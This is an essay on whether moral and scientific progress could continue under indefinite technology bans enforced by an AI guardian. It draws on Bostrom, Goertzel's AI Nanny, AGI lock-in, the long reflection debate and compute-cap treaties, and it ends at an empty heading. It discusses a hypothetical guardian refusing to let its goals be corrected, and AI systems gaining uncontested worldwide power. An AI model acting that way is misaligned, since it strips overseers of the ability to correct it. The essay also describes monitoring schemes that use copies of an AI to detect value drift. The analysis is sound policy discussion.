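# Whether moral and scientific progress can continue under indefinite AI-enforced technology limits

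## What an indefinite AI-enforced limit is and why revising it needs progress

An indefinite AI-enforced limit is a ban with no end date on some technology, enforced worldwide by a powerful AI system. No such system exists, but philosophers and AI researchers have discussed versions of the idea for more than a decade as a way to survive inventions that could wreck civilisation. A ban that makes sense when people adopt it can stop making sense later, and somebody has to be able to notice when it does.

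Mirror bacteria are a concrete case. Many of the molecules of life, like hands, cannot be superimposed on their mirror images. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from the mirror images of such molecules. Nobody can make one yet, and many of the people who might learn how don't want anyone to. A group of researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that no one should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

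Suppose an AI system turns that statement into law and enforces it everywhere indefinitely. A hundred years later, a biologist asks whether the ban is still right.

Whether to revise the ban depends partly on facts, such as whether the scientists of the 2020s were right that a mirror bacterium would spread through people, animals and plants, and whether medicine has since found something that would stop one. It also depends on values, which microbiology can't settle. If the ban has delayed a family of useful drugs, people have to decide how many untreated patients a small cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth. They also have to decide whether wild ecosystems matter for their own sake or only for what people would lose with them. Later generations may answer these questions better than the people who wrote the ban did, but only if science and moral argument have continued in the meantime.

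### The terms

A guardian is an AI system with the power and the mandate to enforce limits on technology worldwide. An indefinite limit stays in force until someone succeeds in changing it. Unlike a permanent limit, it can end, but it does not expire on its own. A revision is a change that people make to the limits because they have learned something about facts or values. A change that an industry obtains through bribery is not a revision.

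Bans also differ in scope. A narrow ban covers a few named dangerous capabilities, while a broad one also covers the general tools and research that lead to them. A narrow ban is easy to define for mirror life because, according to a United Nations University policy brief, mirror molecules carry low risks and self-replicating mirror life carries extraordinarily high ones. Such a ban would prohibit the cells but allow the molecules, including those that chemists hope to use as medicines. But broader limits are already under discussion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and raised regulation of "key enabling technologies" for further discussion. A workshop at the US National Academies discussed how to govern milestones on the way to a self-sufficient mirror bacterium, as well as the bacterium itself.

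The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002, substantively revised 2024) treats "progress" as a normative term because, unlike "change" or "development", it applies only when the later stage is better than the earlier one by some standard. The entry focuses on cognitive progress, which means success in gaining knowledge or approaching the truth, and distinguishes it from technological progress, which means more effective tools and techniques. A ban stops some technological progress by definition, but whether it also stops people from learning more depends on the ban.

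The same entry distinguishes between progress measured from a starting point and progress measured towards a destination. The biologist cares about the second, which here means how close anyone is to knowing whether a mirror bacterium would be deadly. Nobody can measure the distance to an answer they do not have, so estimates must be based on how far people have already come. Science under limits could therefore look healthy, with full journals and busy laboratories, without getting any closer to the one result needed to review the ban.

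Moral progress, likewise, is moral change for the better. *Moral progress*, a survey by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), distinguishes a broad conception from a narrow one. On the broad conception, any morally desirable change counts, including the long fall in European murder rates, which probably owed more to stronger states than to kinder people. On the narrow conception, which the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend, a change counts only if people brought it about by using or improving their moral powers. A tyrant's death from cancer, though welcome, would not count. Examples that do count include granting outsiders equal standing, dropping a prohibition that never had a good reason behind it, such as the ban on interracial marriage, and coining a concept such as sexual harassment, which let people name an injustice and explain it to others.

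Moral progress in the narrow sense is the kind that matters for revising a ban. A guardian that cured every disease would produce huge moral progress in the broad sense, but leave people no better at judging whether its bans were right.

Philosophers disagree about what this improvement consists of. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, so a society progresses as its beliefs get closer to them. Michael Huemer, one of the realists whom Sauer and colleagues discuss, argues that only realism explains why slavery, torture and colonial rule declined so recently and so consistently. Anti-realists account for progress without such truths. Philip Kitcher sees morality as a way to overcome failures of altruism, so norms progress when they become better at overcoming them. Others, such as Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster, explain the same liberal trend by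 the safety and protection that liberal norms offer, which makes them attractive whether or not they are true.

So a realist would warn the biologist that everybody in her century could be wrong about the ban without knowing it. A follower of Kitcher would ask whether the ban still solves the problem it was meant for and what new conflicts it has caused. On either view, someone must be free to criticize an inherited rule. There is reason to expect faults, because if there has been moral progress, earlier societies were deeply wrong about some things, and it is hard to see how ours could rule out being deeply wrong too. A ban with no end date would preserve its makers' mistakes along with whatever they got right.

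### Why anyone would want such a limit

The best-known argument is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

In his main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If the easy method worked, secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover it themselves. Deterrence would fail because, among billions of people, a few would destroy a city whatever the penalty. Physics happens not to work this way, but nobody knew that in advance.

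Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people who would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to dismiss it with any confidence.

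He lists other dangers besides easily made bombs. A technology might give an advantage to whichever great power strikes first, or lead millions of ordinary people to do small harms that add up, as in a much worse version of global warming. It might also carry a risk of a fatal accident that even careful, well-coordinated people would miss.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world: restrict technological development, change the spread of human motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He has little hope for changing motives, because where a single determined person could do the damage, having fewer such people would not help unless none were left. Across all the technologies that might make mass destruction easy, he thinks halving the number of such people would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He puts most weight on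 policing, which in its strong version includes real-time surveillance of everybody, and on governance. Together, he thinks, these would handle most of the dangers and make it safe to continue research.

Bostrom distinguishes between stopping all technological development and giving up particular dangerous technologies. Stopping all of it would require nearly ending invention everywhere, and would itself be an existential catastrophe he calls permanent stagnation, in which civilisation survives but never develops further. He is more open to giving up particular technologies, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify making nuclear weapons easier to build. He would also slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. The leading argument for limits therefore supports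 narrow ones, and by its own standard a sufficiently broad ban would be an existential catastrophe.

Even so, some readers think the sacrifice is too great. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom on the forum LessWrong, describes the hypothesis as a wet blanket over political liberty, technological progress and the belief that liberty produces progress. If that belief is right, policing even a very narrow ban could slow research that the ban doesn't cover.

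Bostrom also notes that vulnerabilities can open and close. The danger begins when someone discovers the easy way to make a bomb, and it ends when later technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. If no protection is possible, the danger may never end. Nobody drafting a ban can know whether it will, which is the strongest reason not to set an end date. Research could later justify lifting the ban, either by showing that it was never needed or by producing a vaccine or detector that makes it unnecessary.

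### The AI Nanny and its 200 years

An earlier proposal, AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), was for a temporary limit. It describes a system roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. The system would hold off runaway technological change while people worked out what sort of future they wanted. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease and scarcity, preventing technologies that threatened its other goals, and refusing actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

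The argument rests on four empirical premises: nobody can in practice halt the advance of technology; ever smaller groups can do more damage with less skill and money; humans will be less and less able to monitor the danger; and an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future immediately. It also rests on the normative premise that a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable. This is why the nanny has a leaving date, though Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary.

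An expiry date is a crude substitute for revision. Suppose a ban is set to last 200 years. If the danger passes by year 20, people go without whatever the ban forbids for another 180 years. If the danger remains at year 200, the protection ends or depends on whatever replaces the ban. An indefinite limit avoids both mistakes if somebody can tell when the danger has passed.

Goertzel tried to leave room for correction. Critics asked him what would happen if the designers specified the goals badly and the machine then refused to let anyone fix them. He responded by adding a goal that the nanny should be open-minded towards thoughtful humans who suggest that it is misinterpreting its instructions, though he admitted that it might misinterpret that goal too. A larger gap, which he does not discuss, is that the provision covers only misinterpretation. It does not help people who have come to believe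 that the goals, correctly read, were wrong, and the design includes a strong inhibition against changing them.

### How AI could make a limit last

Human institutions change their goals, split and collapse, so until recently a ban "with no end date" could rarely be expected to last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change this. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution with AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals, such as banning certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

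The first step toward an indefinite limit is to store the rule and its purpose. People can argue endlessly about what a written constitution was meant to say. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind that understands the rule and its purpose, and consult it about each new case. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means. Copies in many places guard against fire and earthquake, and error correction guards against small faults. With simple repetition, the chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Computation can be protected in the same way with modest overhead, since a calculation of *w* steps needs only on the order of *w* log *w* steps when protected.

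A system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning can shift its values, so storage does not keep the enforcers loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest often resetting systems to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly. For a hard decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and have them debate it. Less-informed versions could supervise better-informed ones and raise an alarm if the two groups' judgments diverged.

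The last step is for the institution to gain uncontested power. With military and economic dominance and as many loyal AI systems as it needed, it would not depend on human soldiers or officials who might change sides. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building such weapons, raising a rival power or escaping into space. Past limits on technology had no such protection. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A worldwide institution would face no such threat from abroad.

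The three are most confident about the steps involving storage and dominance. They are less confident about building AI that has the intended goals and keeps them, a problem nobody had solved when they wrote. But they are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because that much stability is compatible with complete stagnation. Values are easy to keep fixed if nobody minds giving up growth and new technology.

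The checks on drift have a related drawback. A guardian whose values have slipped and a guardian that has learned something important can look the same from the outside, since in both cases the better-informed copy disagrees with the original. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as readily as any others. A very cautious institution could go further and forbid the reasoning that might lead to drift, which would halt progress in philosophy. Its values might be incoherent, and they would survive because nobody was allowed to find out. An even more cautious institution could halt technological and social change, so that no case arose that the original rules did not cover. The paper expresses hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy, and doubt that technological progress alone would cause much drift, but nothing in its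 methods prevents an institution from making either choice.

An institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Some writers want this for a "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. For example, the mirror-bacteria ban could go to a worldwide vote every ten years, with a guardian bound to obey the result. But later votes would be no better than the first if the voters had learned nothing in between.

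## The argument that a stabilised world would stop learning

The long reflection depends on people continuing to learn once the world was safe, and philosophers have already argued about whether they would. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the two Oxford philosophers who did most to promote the long reflection, see it as a way to avoid enormous moral mistakes. Their critics reply that a world stable enough for it would be a bad place to think.

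### What Ord and MacAskill propose

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), as quoted in *What is existential security*, sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity: reach existential security, hold the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential. Existential security is a condition in which the risk of permanently destroying that potential is low and stays low. People would begin the long reflection only after reaching this condition, and would take their time considering what sort of future is best.

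The aim is a final answer. In the passages that *Reading List Preview* (2022) copies from the book, Ord writes that this could be the moral truth, if there is one, or else whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If people still disagreed after that process, the aim would be the future that best reconciled their views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies between them. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on this before making major irreversible changes.

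MacAskill had described the idea in earlier interviews, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. His case starts from moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery on the grounds that some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill wants people today to find their own equally serious errors before they settle other star systems. He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview suggested perhaps a million years. Given a future of billions of years, he thinks spending 10,000 years this way is like spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career, which anyone should do. AI systems could supply arguments, but he would leave the judgments to people, at least at first.

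These proposals would not ban technology. MacAskill's reflection takes place in a world with far more technological power than ours and "amazing empirical understanding". Only irreversible changes have to wait, and *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* gives transhumanist enhancement (re-engineering human beings) and substantial space settlement as examples. Ord even advised against trying to slow technology down. In an interview about *The Precipice* (2020) with the Future of Life Institute, he said that if one country held off, others might run ahead and create a similar amount of risk. He preferred to work on making humanity wiser.

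Neither of them says that economic growth must stop. Critics who picture a world without growth are interpreting the proposal, with some reason, since a civilisation barred from leaving its planet will eventually run short of resources. But this interpretation means that much of the criticism is aimed at a general freeze, which is very different from a ban on mirror bacteria. Some of the criticism still applies to such a ban.

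### Thinking without tests

The main worry is that people think less clearly when they don't suffer for being wrong. Hunters who misjudge their prey go hungry, and a company that misjudges its customers loses money. These pressures give people information and reward them for using it. Without them, ideas would still compete, but the winners might be the ones that are fun to believe, that make the believer look good, or that believers defend by shunning anyone who disagrees. Critics who make this argument say that fashionable errors last longer in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in business.

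The critics argue that practical work such as hunting and trade would help the long reflection, even though this work teaches facts and the reflection is about values. Some moral questions depend partly on facts. It is hard to say how much freedom is worth, for example, without knowing what people do with it. Practical work also trains habits that people can use in moral philosophy, such as following a long chain of logic or dropping a theory that has failed. The critics add that a society that needs engineers will respect those habits.

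The second answer is plausible, but Aristotle's defence of slavery counts against it. The Greek cities of his time fought constantly and traded across the Mediterranean, yet this pressure did not lead them to see that slavery was wrong, because slavery was profitable. Competition corrects false beliefs that harm the people who hold them, but a belief that harms only slaves, animals or people not yet born can survive any amount of competition. Practical pressure is therefore good at correcting mistakes about bridges and epidemics, but much less effective against the mistakes that MacAskill is worried about.

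A different version of the worry, which is harder to answer, comes from a comment on *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post in favour of Ord's idea. The commenter pointed out that any step of an argument might be wrong, so the more steps people take before checking against the world, the more likely they are to have gone badly wrong. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, an argument of 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no error. Mathematicians can safely build much longer arguments because they can check each step. Ethics has no such procedure, and the nearest thing to one is to try a way of living and see what people think of it once they have lived it.

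A contributor to the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, another proposal of this kind, compares making moral judgments about unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data. For example, a high-school student might feel sure of wanting to be a doctor, train for ten years, and discover in the first month of work that it was a mistake. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly doubts that anyone can do moral philosophy in a vacuum.

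According to the blog post, AI will probably shorten the wait, because AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. If the commenter is right, this speed would make the problem worse, because there would be only a few years of experience to check a thousand years' worth of reasoning against.

Very little of this argument applies to a narrow ban. If mirror bacteria were forbidden, people would still fight influenza, run companies, raise children and lose elections, so they would face nearly all the practical tests they face now. The exception is that no one could learn from experience that they were wrong about how dangerous mirror bacteria are. A wrong belief might therefore last because it was dramatic, or because respectable people were expected to hold it. The argument is weak as a prediction about society in general, but fairly strong about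 the one subject on which revising the ban depends.

Safety might also change what people care about. Many people become serious about ethics because they want to stop something terrible. If poverty, disease and factory farming ended, fewer people would build their lives around a cause, and moral reflection might become a leisurely pursuit. That could be a loss, although desperate people also make bad judgments. A ban on mirror bacteria would not end any of these problems. But Goertzel wanted his AI nanny to help abolish disease and scarcity, and if it succeeded, much of the urgency would disappear whether or not it banned anything. Similarly, the critics' prediction that a world without growth would sink into zero-sum politics depends on growth ending, not on whether some technology is forbidden.

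### How progress could be arrested

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published in 1944, the philosopher Karl Popper asked how someone would stop scientific progress. His answer, quoted in *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017), was to close or control the laboratories, then suppress or control the journals and conferences, then the universities, then books, printing, writing and finally speech.

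Popper's point was that everything on the list is a social institution. He was arguing against Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill, who had looked for the source of progress in human psychology. Popper thought science is objective, even if each scientist is biased, because scientists are free to criticise one another. He wrote that competing hypotheses "need advocates, they need a jury, and even a public".

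A ban on making mirror bacteria would control some laboratories, which is the first step on Popper's list. It might also restrict what journals publish, if a published method would help someone build the cell. But it gives no one a reason to go further and stop people from arguing about whether the ban is right.

Popper's remark about advocates is more troubling. Somebody has to defend the hypothesis that mirror bacteria would be harmless, and to do it well they need training, colleagues and probably a laboratory. If there are no careers in the subject, nobody may be left who can make the case competently, even if everyone is free to debate it.

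The physicist David Deutsch gives a broader account in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its own members to notice, and he thinks most societies in history have been static. He argues that their people were as creative as anyone else, but that the societies stayed static because their ideas survived by disabling criticism. Examples include taboos that children learned before they could question them. In a dynamic society, which for Deutsch means above all the West since the Enlightenment, ideas tend to survive because they stand up to criticism.

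Deutsch also denies that a static society is safe. Unforeseen problems will arrive sooner or later, and a society that has stopped creating knowledge won't be able to solve them. This is a strong argument against a general freeze, which would protect people from the dangers its designers knew about and leave them helpless against the rest. It is a much weaker argument against banning a single technology. Chemistry has kept advancing under a treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997.

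On Deutsch's account, what matters is how a rule survives, and a guardian would change that. An ordinary custom can collapse once enough people question it, so its supporters have a motive to silence doubters. A ban that machines enforce does not collapse when people question it, so its supporters could let everyone argue as long as the arguing changed nothing. If criticism could lead to revision, they would again have a motive to silence it. The freedom to criticise a ban is therefore most at risk where criticism is useful, and it would need its own protection.

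### Whether a paused world would start again

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea, mainly for political reasons. In the 2021 essay quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that people's small choices are correlated and can add up within a few decades to a change that could be undone only at enormous cost. For example, the world's cities were rebuilt around the car without anyone deciding that they should be, and rebuilding them around something else would now be expensive. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than is needed to prevent a few disasters such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says this would deserve to be called world government.

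He then argues that people living under the arrangement would get used to a static world of discussion, and that many would come to think it proper and even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place, and the reflection might go on forever.

One reply in the discussion was that the rule could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and delay only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how many resources and how much coordination a reversal would take. If no amount is too much, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. This is a real difficulty for a rule against irreversible change, because it would require someone to police the whole of social life if read strictly and would allow almost everything if read loosely.

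A narrow ban avoids this difficulty because it specifies what is forbidden. A guardian enforcing a ban on mirror bacteria has to look for mirror cells, but it doesn't have to assess other technologies, such as cars. Hanson concedes that it might be possible to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times". An indefinite limit on mirror bacteria would be limited in area but have no end date.

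His point about habit also applies, in a weaker form. Others in the discussion observed that human societies were nearly static for most of history, compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, so people may be well suited to such a life. They meant this as a defence of the long reflection, but it makes Hanson's fear more believable, since people who are comfortable with stasis have little reason to end it. People surrounded by new medicines and machines would not learn to love stasis, but they could still come to see one old ban as part of the natural order, especially if its harm was invisible, as when a patient dies for lack of a drug that nobody was allowed to develop. If lifting the ban required near-unanimity, a handful of people could keep even a narrow ban in force.

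Hanson has since made a stronger historical claim in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026). He writes that outside forces have sometimes unblocked a big change, but that nobody has yet seen a committee with the power to wait until a change looks good and then allow it. Such bodies have typically kept blocking.

This generalisation is too strong. Nuclear power, his example, was held far below what it might have been, but more than 400 reactors are running. In the 1970s molecular biologists paused some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules. But the people who lifted that pause were largely the people who wanted to do the experiments. A guardian would not have that motive, and neither would a committee whose members expected to be blamed for a disaster but not credited for a cure.

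Hanson says that regions which blocked big changes have done badly on average. People know this because other regions went ahead with the changes. Japan's rulers, for example, found out what they had missed when the American warships came. Hanson does not spell out the problem this raises for a worldwide ban, which would leave no other regions for comparison. Nobody could show that the banned technology was harmless, or that going without it had done harm. This objection applies just as much to a narrow ban, provided the ban works.

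### Keeping the process that has worked so far

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, doubts that a lack of time to think is people's main problem. Dai thinks humans are too flawed to be trusted with extremely powerful technology, because they have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. In Dai's view, much of their morality is a status game, and a plausible argument can lead them badly off course. More reflection might only make them more confident in their mistakes.

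Yet humans seem to have made progress on these failings over a very long period, which Dai finds mysterious. He hopes to preserve the environment in which that progress happened, prevent anyone from having the power to derail it permanently, and let the improvement build on itself.

Ord replied that he sees this and the long reflection as parts of the same thing. For thousands of years philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality in a very messy way, and he wants that to continue. He would be cautious about giving the process a formal structure, because that could trap it. He also explicitly includes science, since people need to know what is achievable and what the downsides of each path would be.

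Ord would delay only "potentially existential technologies", meaning those that could destroy humanity's future. His examples are superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability, and spreading through the galaxy. People would wait until they were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. They would then adopt the technologies worth having. Ord says Hanson attacks a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill ever proposed stopping all new technology until the reflection was over.

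If this is what the long reflection means, it looks much like a collection of narrow bans, each open to revision. Most of the case against a frozen world then does not apply, because companies would still fail, epidemics would still need curing and laboratories would stay open. Hanson's question of who would lift the bans remains, as does the question of who would enforce them. Ord has said that going slow on technology is extremely difficult for humanity in practice, and the delay he describes assumes a better-managed world than ours.

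A guardian could supply the missing enforcement. But Ord and Dai both want the process to happen before anyone builds superintelligence, and an AI that could police the whole world might well be the kind of system they want to postpone.

They also disagree about the order of events. Ord would deal with the urgent dangers first and then reflect. Dai doubts that anyone can make the world secure until the correction is largely finished, because flawed people might end the process early out of overconfidence, or steer it somewhere bad and get stuck. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Relying on that is risky with a guardian, because people at the start of the process, with all the faults on Dai's list, would write its mandate, and the guardian could make their errors very hard to undo.

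If the causes of moral progress are a mystery, as in Dai's account, nobody knows which parts of their environment humans can safely remove. The freedom to do biology might be essential, but it would be surprising if the freedom to build mirror bacteria, which no one has ever done, were too. This uncertainty is a reason to keep bans small.

MacAskill has moved to a more general idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate stage from which society is heading towards a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like. Unlike Ord and Dai, MacAskill is describing what should come after superintelligence, so a guardian would fit his account better than theirs.

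The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill borrows the term and suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, scientific knowledge and technological capability, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds that a viatopia should keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time.

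The essay puts knowledge and safety on the same list but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Banning mirror bacteria looks like an easy trade, because people would give up one capability they have never had and avoid what may be an enormous risk. The trade looks much worse if the ban grows to cover most of synthetic biology. The extra safety might be small, and people would lose much of the knowledge they needed to judge whether the ban was worthwhile.

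## Whether a narrow ban can stay narrow

A ban can reach more people even when nobody means to expand it. Suppose that when the guardian starts enforcing a ban on mirror bacteria, only a few laboratories could come close to making one, and each would need years of work and a large budget. The guardian can watch those laboratories and leave everyone else alone. Forty years later, chemists make mirror proteins routinely, biologists build ordinary cells from scratch, and a school could afford the equipment for both. Nobody has broken the ban or changed its wording, but thousands of people could now do the same work in weeks, and the guardian would have to watch them too.

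The guardian can accept a higher chance that someone builds the banned technology, or it can forbid some of the ordinary work that made building it easy. It could also watch everyone more closely, but that would harm free inquiry. So the scientific progress that people need to revise the ban also creates pressure to widen it.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg compares past attempts to control technologies, from margarine (illegal in Canada from 1886 to 1949) to nuclear weapons. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single body made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail against "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. But a technology that needs large, expensive facilities at first can become lightweight later.

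Sandberg also thinks that bans affect research more than use, because most researchers work openly and want to obey the law. After decades of prohibition, recreational drugs are still widely available and criminals keep inventing new ones, but scientific research on the drugs has fallen drastically. A guardian would be harder to evade than the police, but if it banned more upstream work, the scientists with harmless aims would still be the first to stop.

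### The arithmetic for AI

People have tried hardest to measure this effect in AI. Nobody can reliably predict an AI system's abilities before training it, so many proposals limit the computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. He thinks such control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous system.

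Suppose a cap is set at 10^24 operations and the computation needed for a given result falls threefold every year. After ten years it will have fallen by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, so the cap must drop to about 1.7 × 10^19 operations to hold capability constant. At the start, someone with sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the cap. Ten years later, someone with one of those chips would reach the new cap in about five hours. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or nearly fourteenfold over a decade.

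The yearly factor of three comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and it has held up fairly well for what it measures. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study implies a factor of about 2.7. The paper also gives a separate estimate of 3.2, based on the falling price of running AI models after removing the effect of better hardware.

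But the study of language models covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes those stages and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher factor, 16 to 60, for models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race to build superintelligence, and Barnett works there.) Ten is therefore a better central figure than three for training as a whole, though a very uncertain one.

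The last column of the table gives the time until a result that takes 10^24 operations today takes 10^22, which sixteen H100s can do in about a week. That time depends heavily on the rate. The 1.2 in the first row is an invented figure for a world that has banned most of the relevant research.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cap after 5 years | Cap after 10 years | Years until 10^22 is enough |
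|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (hypothetical) | 4.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 25 |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 4 |
| 10 times | 10^19 | 10^14 | 2 |

The bottom row's ten-year figure of 10^14 operations is hard to take literally. It implies that a single H100 could train one of today's leading systems in about a tenth of a second.

Experiments also provide direct evidence that the gains shrink at small scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a twentyfold gain for training runs of about 10^16 operations. The usual estimate for the decade is 22,000-fold, and much of that appears only in very large runs. If so, a cap would hold longer than the simple arithmetic implies, because people working under it couldn't use the improvements that depend on scale. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18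 operations, so the conclusions about large runs are a long extrapolation, as Epoch AI points out.

All these rates also come from a world without a cap, where the best-funded researchers had little reason to work on small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which AI capabilities eventually stagnate if computation stops growing. But it adds that people facing a long-term limit might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

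### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed response to this problem is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would run it.

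The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that several public models had already passed in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips, though they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that if governments limited only computation, better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of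 progress.

The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, on making AI chips, and on designing more efficient ones. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any research the technical body prohibited.

The exemptions are substantial. People could keep using the AI systems they already have. Researchers could work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the work did not advance AI's general abilities. The technical body could also license training runs above the cap for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

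This ban is still broad, because it covers the general research that leads to superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI, but they accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, whereas the companies that make the relevant hardware employ around a million people, though few of them do the crucial research. It would also be hard to define which research the ban covers, since a better way to train a drug-discovery model might be a better way to train a general one.

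The ban could widen further. The draft would allow restrictions on other approaches to AI, including some inspired by the brain, if they start to look capable of producing superintelligence. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from both the United States and China. Either country could also block any loosening, which Scher and colleagues intend as protection against short-term pressure. But this means the rules could not be relaxed as quickly as they could be tightened in an emergency, even after a reassuring discovery.

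The research restrictions target people, and Barnett says they would be far less effective if AI systems could do AI research themselves. Enforcers would then have to control what people do with AI models they already have, which is a much bigger job because a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that existing systems could not contribute much to AI research, an assumption that looks less safe now.

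### The parallel in biology

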